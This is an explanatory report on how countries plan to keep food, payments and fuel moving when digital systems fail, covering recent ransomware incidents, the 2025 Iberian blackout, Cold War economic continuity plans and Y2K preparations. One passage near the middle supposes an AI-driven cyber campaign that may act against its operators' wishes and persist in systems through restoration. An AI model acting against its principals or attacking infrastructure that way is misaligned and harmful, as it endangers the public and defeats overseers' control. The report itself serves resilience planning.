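# National preparedness programs for running society without digital systems

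## What stops when a country's digital systems fail?

Some governments keep plans for feeding, paying and supplying their people when computers, networks or data fail or become unreliable. In Sweden these plans are part of total defence, which gives the armed forces, civil agencies, companies and residents duties in preparing for war. Finland has a security of supply system to maintain the production, services and infrastructure that people and national defence need during serious disruptions. The American term is continuity of the economy (COTE), which means planning to keep essential economic functions going after a national disaster and to restart the rest in a chosen order. US law has required such a plan since 2021. During the Cold War governments planned how to run an economy after a nuclear attack, and in the late 1990s they prepared for computers that might misread the year 2000.

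National planners assume that digital defences have already failed, perhaps in many places, and work out how bread, wages and medicine will reach people until systems are restored. This differs from the usual work of a cybersecurity team, which tries to keep attackers out of a single organisation such as a bank or power station. Tracing one ordinary purchase back to its origins gives an idea of how much planners have to replace.

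### The purchase of a loaf of bread

At a supermarket till, a scanner reads each product's barcode, and a computer looks up the price, records the sale and releases the cash drawer. In July 2021, ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's machines until somebody pays, hit a supplier of Coop, one of Sweden's largest supermarket chains. Tills and self-service stations stopped working, and only five of Coop's more than 800 shops were unaffected, according to The Record's *Supermarket chain Coop closes 800 stores following Kaseya ransomware attack*. Most were still shut two days later, according to *Hackers want $70 million for Kaseya decryption* from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

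For most card payments in Spanish shops, the shop's payment provider sends a request over the network to the bank that issued the card. The bank confirms who the customer is, checks the balance, assesses the risk of fraud and sends back an approval (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025, *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*).

The sale also lowers a stock count, and software orders more bread when the count is low. Victoria McKenzie-Gould of the British retailer Marks & Spencer told members of parliament that even a simple visit to a shop depends on many systems exchanging data (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Criminals had broken into the company's network in April 2025. Another British chain, the Co-op, was attacked the same month. Its tills kept working, but for about two weeks it had to use emergency procedures to send food orders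 to its shops, according to testimony by its digital chief, Rob Elsey, reproduced on the website Beyond the Vote.

A warehouse's computer holds the location of every pallet. In April 2021, ransomware left three warehouses of the Dutch firm Bakker Logistics without software for a week. Staff could not receive orders, and the buildings were too large to search for pallets, the company's director explained in Loginext's *Hack at Bakker Logistics solved, AH shelves stocked again*. Staff also could not plan the lorry runs. Half the lorries, with around 250 drivers, did not go out, according to Supply Chain Movement's *Hack at logistics service provider causes cheese shortage*, and some supermarkets ran out of cheese.

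Lorries run on diesel, which tankers collect from fuel terminals. A cyberattack on two German fuel companies in January 2022 left 11 terminals working at limited capacity. Many tankers could not load because loading had become largely automatic, traders said in S&P Global's *German oil terminals, tank farms operating at 'limited capacity' after cyber attack* (2022). The attack also disrupted payments at hundreds of filling stations, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattackers Target Key Fuel-Distribution Firms in Europe*.

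Card approvals, stock orders and lorry schedules all travel over telephone and data networks. Those networks need electricity, as do the till, the warehouse and the pump that fills the lorry. The electricity supply in turn depends on communications networks, which grid operators use to monitor and control power stations, and on fuel, which repair crews need to reach a broken line. So no part of the bread's supply chain could restart on its own and then bring back the rest.

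### Four kinds of failure

When part of a country's digital systems fails, a shop's options depend on which part it is. A fallback is a slower or simpler way of doing a task when the normal digital system is unavailable. It can work well in one kind of failure and be useless in another.

If data links fail but machines and electricity still work, shops can take offline card payments, which they accept without contacting the bank and settle later. The terminal checks that the chip is genuine and the PIN is correct, and the bank sets a maximum amount in advance. Spanish cash machines dispense money only after online approval, so without a data link they cannot dispense cash, even with a generator.

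Offline card payments don't work when the tills themselves are disabled. Coop's Swedish shops had power and a data link in July 2021, but they lacked working tills. DW's *Ransomware attack* (2021) reported that some grocery stores couldn't fall back on cash either, because it was locked in the registers. A printed price list and an open cash box would have been more useful that weekend than any backup for the card network.

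It is harder to respond when the machines run and the data are present, but nobody can trust them. Marks & Spencer and the Co-op come nearest to this case. Both companies shut down systems themselves because intruders had been inside, and McKenzie-Gould said more than half of Marks & Spencer's systems stayed unaffected even at the height of the attack. But the companies doubted the safety of their systems, and neither reported that anyone had falsified its records. False stock counts or account balances would be harder to handle, because sales and deliveries would continue for a while and staff would have no alarm to signal when to switch to paper. A live duplicate of a database can rescue a bank whose data centre has burned down, but it doesn't protect against false entries because it copies them too. Staff would need an older copy, stored separately, and a way to tell which date's records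 were still correct.

Electricity can fail as well, as it did across Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Spanish card terminals have batteries that last about 24 hours in average use, longer than the blackout, so most were ready to take payments. But many shops closed because they had no working computer, invoicing tool or weighing scale. Cremades and colleagues compared the day with a similar Monday three weeks earlier and found that card payments fell by about 55%. The drop passed 80% at small retailers at the worst moments, while large retailers, which more often had generators and could accept cards offline, saw almost no drop in the early afternoon. Some of the decline came from customers who put off their shopping, so the figures overstate how many payments the equipment failures prevented. The blackout also cut data links, which in many areas came back only two hours after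 the power.

### Cascades, buffers and restoration

In a cascading failure, the loss of one system brings down others that depend on it, and those bring down more. *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010), written for the German parliament's technology assessment office, traces a hypothetical cascade from a power cut lasting at least two weeks across several German states.

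Landline telephones stop at once. Mobile base stations fail within minutes, either because callers overload them or because their short-lived emergency power runs out. Most filling stations close, and private car traffic falls quickly after the first 24 hours. Food warehouses hold large stocks, but most of the food is frozen, and very few warehouses can supply their own emergency power for more than two days. Shops empty within days. By the end of the first week medical care is breaking down, partly because hospitals receive patients from nursing homes and dialysis centres that have closed. These failures also make repairs harder. To restart the region's telephone network, engineers would have to charge thousands of batteries and fill thousands of fuel tanks, with little fuel available and no telephones to arrange deliveries.

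This is a forecast by experts. No earlier outage that Petermann and colleagues considered had lasted more than a few days, and their timings are for Germany in 2010. Spain's blackout lasted only hours, so it could test only the start of the forecast. It supported one prediction, that the systems connecting banks would keep working while the public lost the means to pay. Spain's central payment systems kept processing throughout. Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* reports that fewer than 4% of the country's cash machines had an alternative power source, and that some machines went out of service while they still held banknotes.

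A buffer, as planners use the word, is the time a stock or fallback can cover needs without normal resupply or repair. Examples are the two days of emergency power at a German food warehouse and the 24 hours of charge in a card terminal's battery. A supply chain works only as long as its shortest buffer. A terminal with a day of charge left is no use in a shop whose scales stopped at 12:33, and a month's flour is little use to a bakery with fuel for only a weekend.

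A fallback also has to cope with the volume of work. When the disruption of early 2022 reached fuel terminals around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp, loading continued but slowed, because staff had to prepare by hand the documents that software normally produced. Argus Media's *Cyberattack drives up European product margins* reports that those directly involved called the effect on shipments limited. Bakker Logistics had also expected to manage much of its work by hand, but that proved too optimistic. The difference is probably that the terminals' software handled paperwork about fuel whose location everyone knew, while Bakker's held the only usable record of where the goods were. Clerks with notepads could not reconstruct that record for hundreds of lorries in a few days. The Co-op's depots fell between the two, reverting to existing manual procedures but working much less efficiently.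 Asked whether the paper systems had been ready, the company's general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, replied that they were there, but that what mattered was how often anyone tested them.

Restoring damaged or untrusted digital systems to safe use can take much longer than the break-in. Intruders entered Marks & Spencer's network on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed them two days later. In July its chairman, Archie Norman, still expected work on background systems to continue into October or November. Recovery was slow partly because the company initially allowed no remote working and required everyone who touched the systems to do so inside a protected data centre. The Co-op spotted its intruders within minutes but still had to rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment, so restoring service would take roughly 14 days. The Record reported that Co-op staff expected shelves to take weeks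 to refill even if the logistics systems came back immediately. A fallback therefore has to last through the attack, the rebuilding and the restocking.

### Continuity of government, of a company and of an economy

Continuity of government means that ministers and officials can still make decisions and reach one another. In the German scenario, emergency generators keep the federal government's networks running for two or three days, well after most of the public has lost telephone and internet. The government could still issue orders, but it would struggle to get them to the people who had to act on them, and its working networks would not help shops sell food.

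Most companies plan for their own continuity. Nick Folland, Marks & Spencer's general counsel, advised other firms to "make sure that you can run your business on pen and paper". Norman estimated that banks probably pay for three times the cloud computing capacity they need. He said a retailer cannot afford to do that, so its staff must be ready to go back to clipboards.

Plans of this sort rely on suppliers and competitors that still work, so even sound company plans can fail together. When the Co-op's shelves emptied, people in most places could buy food from another chain. But on the Scottish island of Islay, where the Co-op runs the only large grocery, the company had to set up a temporary ordering and delivery process. If all the large chains lost their systems in the same week, people across the country would have no working chain to turn to, and every chain would be looking for the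 same lorries and diesel.

Continuity of the economy covers decisions that no company can take alone, such as whether the next delivery of diesel goes to a hospital, a bakery or a telephone exchange. It mainly concerns critical infrastructure, the systems such as power, water, communications, transport and finance whose failure would endanger lives or the economy. Finland rehearses how sectors depend on one another in a national exercise named TIETO, which brings together companies and authorities from many sectors. The 2022 round simulated a nationwide payments disruption because, as a financial industry representative said in Finance Finland's *Resilience of the payment infrastructure is being tested* (2022), every link in the chain of production and trade depends on the financial sector. The round that began in 2026 concentrates on food. Technology Industries of Finland's *TIETO26 Exercise*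 describes food suppliers as highly digitalised and dependent on other sectors. In the United States, Wells and Laskey (2023), in *Recommendations with corresponding justifications to policy and regulatory decision-makers/institutions*, found that some federal plans for individual sectors name their dependencies on others, but could not tell how much anyone prepares for them or practises.

### The test of an AI-driven cyber campaign

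In the incidents described so far, either a few companies failed while the rest of the economy worked, or nearly everything failed for a few hours. Outages can also come close together. *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that Microsoft services, US air traffic control and several large American banks all had trouble within about a week in November 2026, with no common cause that authorities could identify. An AI-driven cyber campaign is a sustained set of attacks on many systems in which AI does most of the work, whether people direct it or it acts against their wishes. Such a campaign could be both broad and long. It might strike tills, warehouses and fuel terminals in the same weeks, so that no competitor could step in. If the attacker also had persistence, the ability to stay in systems or return to them after defenders begin restoration,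 a two-week rebuild like the Co-op's might have to start again before it had finished. Fallbacks and stocks that last for days or weeks would then have to cover a repair with no fixed end. The value of preparedness programs would be in keeping more people supplied with food, money and medicine during such a campaign, since they do little to make one less likely.

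## How did Cold War governments plan to run the economy after a nuclear attack?

The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *National plan for civil defense and defense mobilization* (October 1958) set out in 32 loose-leaf pages how the United States would survive a nuclear war. By April 1959 officials also had *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus*, with separate plans attached for food, manpower, fuel, transport and economic stabilisation. In December 1964 the Office of Emergency Planning, part of the president's staff, replaced the 1958 plan with *The National Plan for Emergency Preparedness*, a sixteen-chapter book sold to the public for 75 cents.

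The 1964 planners thought nuclear war the least likely of the emergencies they considered, but they wrote mostly about it because it would be the hardest to handle. They expected that enough food and water would be left to keep people alive, though seldom where people needed them. Several days might pass before anyone had even a rough picture of the damage, so governors and town officials would have to act first, following federal guidance, until the federal government could take charge again.

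The planners also decided to keep money in use and wanted to avoid barter or any other substitute. People would still buy food with their wages, but at controlled prices and in limited amounts.

### The first days

The US government would begin by freezing prices, rents, wages and salaries. Survivors would have about as much money as before, but many of the goods they could buy would have been destroyed, so prices would probably soar without a freeze. The Labor Department's regional offices would control pay. Governors and local authorities would control prices and rents until a new Economic Stabilization Agency could take over.

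Shops would then stop selling food, fuel and other essentials for at least five days, though they could still supply essential local users, fill prescriptions and sell perishables about to spoil. Officials would use the pause to count stocks, register residents and print ration documents from proofs that Washington had sent beforehand. Rationing would be severe at first, even in places that seemed to have plenty, because nobody would know when the next delivery was coming.

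The Commerce Department planned a system of priority allocation for factories, under which scarce goods would go first to users such as hospitals, utilities and food producers. Firms making essential goods would get priority for repair parts and materials without having to apply. Officials could also order suppliers to set aside part of their stock.

The public could read the plan, but many of the detailed orders were secret. Lefkowitz's *A well-regulated apocalypse* describes the Code of Emergency Federal Regulations, standby rules first issued in July 1965 and last amended in 1981. For the first 48 hours, railways could carry only military, atomic energy and civil defence cargo into an attacked area, and lorries and barges had to wait 72 hours. After that, priority goods included food, medical supplies, repair materials and fuel. A carrier stuck with perishable cargo could sell it if no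 instructions came within 72 hours, but owed the profit to the shipper.

Most of the Code's 21 chapters were blank in 1965. The Treasury's banking rules dated from January 1961, but the Agriculture Department's standby orders on processing and distributing food did not enter the Code until March 1977. The 1964 plan had already included a chapter on food.

President Nixon's *Executive Order 11490* (1969) consolidated duties from 21 earlier executive orders and two defence mobilisation orders, and divided them among the departments. It directed the departments to make plans, but under Section 105 they could not carry them out without an act of Congress or a further order from the president. In peacetime, the system therefore consisted of written instructions and whatever supplies the agencies had bought.

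### Cash, banks and cheques

The United States did stockpile banknotes. The 1964 planners wanted emergency currency spread around the country in advance, and in 1968 the Federal Reserve's governors approved a large store at Culpeper, Virginia, for Reserve Banks in the eastern United States. The Federal Reserve dedicated its bunker there on 10 December 1969, according to Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's Communications and Records Center (Culpeper, Virginia)*. The bunker was about 70 miles south-west of Washington and had reinforced concrete walls a foot thick, with up to four feet of earth on top.

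In a February 1970 memo, *Shipments of currency to Culpeper*, Ring told the governors that deliveries of new banknotes were about to begin. The vault still had no protected line to the state police, and nobody had worked out how the army would defend it, but Ring judged the risk too small to justify further delay. *The Federal Reserve Has Created an Entire Page* (Notes on the Crises, 2025) describes how the memo was released through a freedom of information request.

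Published figures for the stored cash differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mount Pony* gives $1 billion, and a Gizmodo article gives about $4 billion during the 1970s. WNYC's *In The Event Of Attack, Here's How The Government Plans* gives $2 billion, meant to last the 18 months before the government could print money again. Brookings gives "several billion", held until 1988. Some of these figures may differ because the stock changed over the years. Even $4 billion was less than $20 for each of the roughly 203 million Americans in the 1970 census, so the stored cash could only have supplemented the notes that people already held.

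The banking rules were meant to make that cash last. Emergency Banking Regulation No. 1, which Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson issued on 10 January 1961, required every bank to stay open during its usual hours unless the area was unsafe or the staff or building was gone. A branch cut off from its head office could lend, borrow and move premises on its own authority. Customers could withdraw cash only for purchases customarily made in cash, and a bank running short could refuse even those withdrawals. Larger payments would be made by cheque, but cheques for $1,000 or more, roughly two months' income for a typical family, would need federal permission. Lending would stop, with exceptions for the war effort.

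Savings and loan associations, where many households kept their savings, had similar rules from November 1964. They could pay out money for living costs, rebuilding, taxes and payrolls, and a signed statement of the purpose was enough proof. These rules would have stopped a panic from emptying the surviving institutions while still letting employers pay wages.

Even a sound bank can run out of cash if everyone wants it at once. Under Federal Reserve rules of January 1962, its regional banks could lend with very little paperwork, and any surviving regional bank could do the work of one that had closed. Commercial banks that could not raise money could pay one another with interest-free promissory notes backed by the government bonds they held, and the recipients had to accept these notes.

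Cheques were harder to plan for, because a cheque normally has to return to the bank of the person who wrote it before the payment is final, and an attack might have destroyed that bank. The 1964 plan provided for the cheque to clear anyway, subject to official limits. Suppose a farmer in western Kansas has a cheque from a grain merchant who banked in Kansas City. He pays it into his local bank, which mails it to the regional Federal Reserve Bank. If the Kansas City head office has been destroyed, the Oklahoma City branch takes over, then Omaha, then Denver. If those have been destroyed too, the cheque goes to a commercial bank on a list of cheque agents. The farmer's bank could mail the cheque free, because the postal service would not charge for ordinary letters during the emergency.

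Working out who owed what after an attack would require copies of the lost records. For *Corporate Civil Defense*, Zuckerman (1981) visited the Kansas City Reserve Bank's emergency office, 650 feet down in a salt mine at Hutchinson, Kansas. A vault next to the office held bank records on microfiche (sheets of film with miniature photographs of documents), and new copies arrived every day. During drills, staff used to go down and rebuild the records from these copies. The bank's emergency coordinator, John Nolan, told Zuckerman that this "always worked", but budget cuts had ended the practice. This is one bank's account of its own tests, but most of these plans had weaker evidence to support them.

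The Treasury planned separately for federal payments. By June 1969 it had stocked its relocation sites with kits of blank cheques, typewriters, adding machines and cheque-signing machines. Reserve Banks would pay any Treasury cheque without examining the signature or looking for alterations. Officials had evidently decided to accept some forgery so that payments could be made quickly.

None of this settled who would bear the losses. A bank's deposits are backed by the loans it has made, and a mortgage on a destroyed house whose owners may be dead is worth nothing. If depositors took the loss, people in undamaged towns could lose their savings because their bank had lent to a destroyed city, and few people would then accept a cheque. If the government compensated everyone in full, there would be as much money as before but far fewer goods to buy.

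The 1964 planners sought a compromise. The government would promise that anyone could deal with a bank without fear that war losses would make it insolvent. It would share losses "equitably" across the economy to keep it working, but would guarantee nothing to any individual. Debts would stand, with relief in cases of hardship. The planners didn't settle how the sharing would work, and five years later *Executive Order 11490* still assigned the Treasury to lead the development of plans for it. The government had a procedure for clearing a defunct bank's cheques, but its published plans didn't settle who would finally pay for them.

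### Could production overtake consumption?

The banking rules would matter only if there were goods to buy. The economist Sidney Winter studied this problem at RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), he wrote that survivors would live at first on stocks left over from before the war, and that the economy would be viable if production overtook consumption before those stocks ran out. He considered a solution satisfactory only if it was permanent.

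Suppose, for example, that survivors have six months of food in stock, and that farms and mills restart from nothing and improve steadily. If production takes twelve months to match consumption, it will meet half of that year's needs, and the stocks will just cover the rest. If it takes fourteen months, the stocks will run out first. If production started at half the required level, the same stocks would allow two years for recovery. A country whose stocks run out too soon has to cut consumption to whatever it can produce, and hungry workers without spare parts will then produce less.

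Winter estimated how much production would be possible in a range of situations, leaving aside how well people would organise it, and did not predict who would win. He also offered tentative judgements about how heavy an attack would make viability unlikely without advance preparation. Because his results are upper limits, a country that fails his test cannot recover as it stands, but one that passes may still fail for other reasons.

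Jack Hirshleifer, also at RAND, was more hopeful in *Economic Recovery* (1965). He compared the resources likely to survive with what people would need and expected a time of privation, but found no historical grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery. His earlier survey of disasters included Germany and Japan after 1945. Both recovered remarkably well, but with help from an undamaged United States, and that help is too important to leave out of the comparison. Germany also shows the danger of freezing prices. While official prices were fixed and the currency was nearly worthless, farmers had little reason to sell food to the cities. Goods reappeared in shops within days of the currency reform of June 1948.

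Critics thought organisation and trust would break down well before physical limits mattered. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argued that an efficient recovery would start with a national survey of what was left, but that the surviving government probably couldn't carry one out and people would hide their stocks for fear of confiscation. Workers might refuse to move near a working factory if there was no decent housing for their families. Nobody would invest in repairing a building if its ownership was hopelessly confused. The country might even split into regions that fought one another.

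When people hide goods, there is less time to restore production. If people in the invented example hide a third of the food, the official stock falls from six months' supply to four, and the deadline for restoring production falls from twelve months to eight, even though nothing more has been destroyed.

Arthur Katz and Sima Osdoby went further, arguing in a 1982 paper for the Cato Institute that planners had greatly understated the damage to society. The government had taken the possibility of such damage seriously for years. Its Office of Civil Defense had commissioned *Vulnerabilities of Social Structure* (Vestermark, Heer and colleagues, 1966), a study of the social effects of an attack, to which Winter contributed. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, another official publication, listed "economic breakdown" as an obstacle alongside epidemics and radiation.

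According to a 1979 consultant's report for the federal emergency agency, quoted by Zuckerman, years of research had found no "single factor" that would rule out recovery. This does little to answer the critics, who feared that several things would fail together, each making the others worse. They did not need to show that Winter's calculations were wrong, because he had set aside the problem of organisation in order to make them. For a heavy attack, the critics seem to have had the better case, though neither view has been tested.

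### What outlived the plans

*The Government of Emergency* (Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff, 2021) traces today's idea of critical infrastructure back to this kind of work. During the Second World War, American analysts chose bombing targets by identifying the plants and power supplies on which much of an enemy's industry depended. Planners later applied the same methods to the United States to work out which systems an enemy could cripple and what else would then stop. Their successors extended the approach to floods and other emergencies that involved no enemy. On this account, the lasting product of nuclear planning was a way of seeing the country as a set of vital, interdependent systems with weak points that a government can find and reduce in advance. The 1964 plan already contained the core of this idea in its warning that losses in damaged areas would soon affect undamaged ones.

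Britain relied more on stockpiled food. The government stored basic foods such as flour, sugar and fats in depots around the country in case an attack closed the ports. It also planned to divide the country into regions, each under a commissioner with sweeping powers who would govern from a protected headquarters if London could not. These plans suited a small country that imported much of its food and might lose its capital in the first hour of an attack. After the Cold War ended, ministers saw little reason to keep paying for them, and in the first half of the 1990s the government disposed of the food and closed the depots and regional headquarters.

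The American system faded more gradually. Shell shut its underground emergency headquarters in 1975 because, one of its managers told Zuckerman, the company no longer thought it practical to protect against something "that can't be protected against". The cash stored at Culpeper was removed in 1988. In November of that year Ronald Reagan replaced Nixon's order with a new one, according to *Executive Order 12656 Synopsis*. The Culpeper bunker stopped serving as an emergency seat of government in July 1992, and in November 1997 Congress authorised its transfer to the Library of Congress, which wanted to store films and sound recordings there.

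### Paper, local stocks, cash and clerks

A broad digital failure would in some ways do much less damage than the attack these planners had in mind. Ovens, mills and lorries would mostly survive, so production could restart as soon as people could organise it. But the critics expected organisation to fail first, and the Cold War plans avoided that problem by using resources that have since become scarce.

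The 1961 banking regulation let a branch carry on without its head office, which was useful only if the branch had its own records and people who could work from them. When Zuckerman visited, the office in the salt mine had 14 steel desks, old typewriters, hand-operated calculators, a telex machine and a ham radio. The typewriters and calculators didn't need a network. By 1969, though, some Treasury offices already kept their payrolls on magnetic tape and punched cards, with backup copies that they updated monthly, and seven computers in the Culpeper bunker handled the country's electronic transfers between banks. The bunker also held banknotes for use if such systems were gone.

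The planners also assumed that surviving records would be accurate, although falsified records are harder to notice than missing ones. *Executive Order 11490* called for ways to re-create evidence of assets and debts that was "destroyed or inaccessible".

Closing the shops for five days to count stocks made sense in towns where shops and warehouses held plenty of goods and families had enough food at home to last until the shops reopened. Modern supermarkets keep little on hand because they order small amounts often, and after a failure like the one at Bakker Logistics, officials would be unable to find even that stock.

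People also use less cash now. Planners limited withdrawals on the assumption that people already carried notes for everyday shopping and made other payments by cheque. A cheque names the payer, the bank and the sum, so a clerk can process it weeks later and hundreds of miles away. A customer who normally pays by card has no such document to offer when the terminal stops working.

Banks, post offices and government departments also had clerks who handled paper all day and would have needed little training to do the same work in a mine. When Zuckerman asked Nolan what would happen if the bank's chosen employees couldn't reach Hutchinson in time, Nolan replied that the bank could get people and equipment from the junior college in town.

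## What did preparing for the year 2000 computer problem show?

By the 1990s, software did much of the work that Cold War planners had expected clerks to do. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. When 2000 arrived, many programs would read 00 as 1900. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34. A year later, it would subtract 65 from 0 and get minus 65. Programs made similar calculations to pay pensions, charge interest and check whether a bank card had expired.

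The fault, known as Y2K, worried governments because so many systems had it and all of them would reach the year 2000 at once. A backup computer running the same program would fail along with the original. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Year 2000 Problem* that even a repaired system could get bad data by exchanging records with an unrepaired one.

Programmers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year or use a quicker repair called windowing. With windowing, they picked a cut-off such as 30, and the program read two-digit years below it as years in the 2000s and the rest as years in the 1900s. Two repaired programs with different cut-offs could still place the same two-digit year in different centuries, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

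There were also 30 to 50 billion embedded chips in the world, many of them in places such as power stations and chemical plants. At first nobody, including the manufacturers, knew how many of the chips depended on the date.

### Repairs, tests and plans

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, declared Y2K a high-risk problem in February 1997. That May, only 21% of the most important systems at 24 large departments and agencies could handle the new date, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In February 1998 Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen in charge.

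The council set up more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electric power and finance, led by federal agencies and joined by more than 250 outside organisations. The groups assessed each sector's readiness, and the council published four summaries of the results. In its final report, cited by GAO, the council said that companies had at first been afraid to share information because they might break antitrust law or be sued over statements about their products. In October 1998 Congress limited their liability for good-faith statements, and some large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones. Telephone companies also began to assess the power industry, banks to assess telephone companies, and power companies to assess both banks and telephone companies.

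Agencies had to test repaired systems together, because a single payment or order passes through many computers. The Defense Department traced the route information took during each of its main missions and tested every system on that route together. It ran 31 major end-to-end tests. By December 1999, agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready.

GAO also wrote a guide to contingency planning, which the White House budget office adopted for federal use. In May 1999 the budget office told agencies to submit outlines of how they would keep services going if the repaired computers failed.

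### The changeover

President Clinton set up an Information Coordination Center in June 1999 to monitor the date change. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), a GAO testimony to Congress, describes how it worked. From 28 December to 7 January, agencies, states and industry groups reported their condition twice a day as green (normal), yellow (reduced service) or red (significantly reduced service). About 750 localities also sent in reports. Staff at the centre followed up rumours and found that a report of a fault in a hospital's dispensing system was false.

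About 175 to 200 people staffed the centre, and the federal emergency agency put some 800 of its employees on duty. Emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at the same time, which the Senate committee believed had never happened before in anticipation of a single hazard. One New York State power company planned to have more than 1,000 staff working, according to Uenuma (2019).

The timing also helped. Because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, banks and stock exchanges could run final tests before they opened for business. Midnight reached New Zealand 18 hours before it reached New York, so American officials could watch for trouble elsewhere first.

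### Cash for a run that never came

Even if every bank's computers worked, frightened customers could have emptied the cash machines. In August 1999 the Federal Reserve (1999) expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of the year, more than all the dollars then circulating inside the United States. That came to over $700 for each American, far more than the Cold War store at Culpeper had held, even after adjusting for inflation.

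The Federal Reserve sent banks and other lenders about $80 billion in cash in the last quarter of 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier. Most of the Y2K cash never left the banks' vaults, according to the Deseret News' *No big dash for cash so funds head to Fed* (2000), and about $70 billion was soon on its way back to the Federal Reserve. Banks could also borrow from a special Federal Reserve facility, but their borrowing peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December, according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*.

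The amount the public withdrew is harder to determine. Lambert and Stanton report in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* that currency in circulation rose by 22.1% in the year to December 1999, to $601.2 billion. At the usual growth of 8%, it would have reached about $532 billion, so the excess was about $70 billion. But currency in circulation includes notes in commercial banks' vaults as well as those held by the public. If most of the excess stayed in the vaults, the public took out less than $35 billion extra, or about $125 per American, and some of those notes went abroad.

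The stockpile was expensive for the banks, because notes in a vault earn no interest. American Banker's *Costly Post-Y2k Bank Burden* quoted the head of one New York bank as saying, "It is costing us a fortune to keep the extra cash around." The stockpile's benefit is hard to measure, because knowing that cash was available may have kept people from queuing for it.

### What went wrong

In the most widespread failure Willemssen described, a card payment program charged shop customers twice, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. More than 7,000 small merchants had not upgraded the program, although its supplier said it had warned them in February 1999.

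A bank that passed on payments for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, could not receive them electronically, so at least $50 million reached hospitals and nursing homes a day late. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had also received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. A fault at a ground station stopped the Defense Department from processing data from one of its satellite intelligence systems, which did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear warning systems failed at eight American airports for up to two hours and 12 minutes. In Britain, about 5% of bank-supplied card terminals had trouble a few days before the new year because they checked dates four days ahead.

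Some repairs caused new failures. In Milwaukee, a telephone company's updated software introduced so many errors into the government listings that the company agreed to reprint them.

These reports miss many incidents, because a company had no reason to publicise a fault it could quietly fix. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some. But computers also fail every day for other reasons. At any moment, 1% to 2% of America's 227,000 cash machines were broken or empty, according to Computerworld's *Y2K* (2000). Even allowing for unreported faults, there was no sign of a major breakdown in any country.

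### Were the repairs necessary?

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion on Y2K. The federal share was about $8.5 billion. In an interview published in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen put the worldwide total at around $200 billion, while other estimates ran as high as $600 billion. Some of the money went to replacing computers that organisations would have replaced within a few years anyway.

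After the new year passed quietly, many people outside the computer industry concluded that the problem had been a hoax. The National Academies suggested in a study of the US Air Force's repairs that this reaction had discouraged serious analysis. As a result, much of the evidence comes from people who had directed the work, sold it or pressed for it.

Koskinen argued that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed. He said Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems would have stopped. Martyn Thomas, who had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte and later audited the program at Britain's air traffic control service, also credited the repairs with preventing failures in a lecture (Thomas, 2017). Both men knew the systems well, but both had a stake in the answer.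 Koskinen was also comparing the actual effort with almost none. A sceptic could accept that banks had to repair their ledgers and still ask whether many other organisations could have waited to see what broke.

Sceptics could point to the countries and firms that had done little. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that more than 90% of American doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized firms had yet to address the problem in February 1999. Most analysts thought that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, yet none of them suffered a serious breakdown.

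But a firm that had done nothing by February 1999 still had ten months. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000) drew on surveys of people involved and found that companies that started late usually met the deadline. Late starters could use what others had learned. For example, it took about a year of testing to establish that lifts were safe, and a country that began in 1999 could leave its lifts alone. Many poorer countries had analogue power and telephone equipment that the date did not affect. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

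The sceptics have a much better case on embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000. The earlier forecast, which had fed fears about power stations and refineries, was at least 2,000 times too high. Still, engineers could not have learned this without testing, which also led them to faults in the software that controlled equipment. At some airports, Koskinen said, the system that switched the runway lights on and off was faulty, although the chips in the lights were fine.

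The most useful evidence comes from systems that nobody had repaired. The merchants who ignored their supplier's warning charged people twice, so the fault was real, but it was fairly easy to fix. By 26 January the card companies had corrected the vast majority of the duplicate charges, because their own computers worked and the trouble came from one known program. If the big banks had waited too, they would all have needed the same programmers in the same week. Koskinen said that some federal agencies had needed more than four years to finish their repairs. It was probably right to repair the large financial and government systems in advance, while many small, isolated ones could have waited. The surviving evidence does not show how the $100 billion was divided between the two.

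### A poor rehearsal for an attack

Y2K tested whether a country could repair its computers in time. It showed much less about whether people could manage without them, because organisations wrote many fallback plans but hardly used them. Nobody switched off working systems for a week to test this, as they might in an exercise.

The fallbacks that people did use were mostly small. Guam processed food stamps and several other welfare programs by hand because its replacement systems were late. Seven of the eight computers that dispatched police in the Navajo Nation failed, and staff worked manually during the repairs, which technicians finished by 19 January. In Florida and Kentucky, fewer than 150 unemployed people had to post paper claim forms, which officials had given them in advance. Medicare's contractors sent their payment files to the bank on diskettes by overnight mail. This worked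 well, but only because the mail was running and both the contractors and the bank had working computers.

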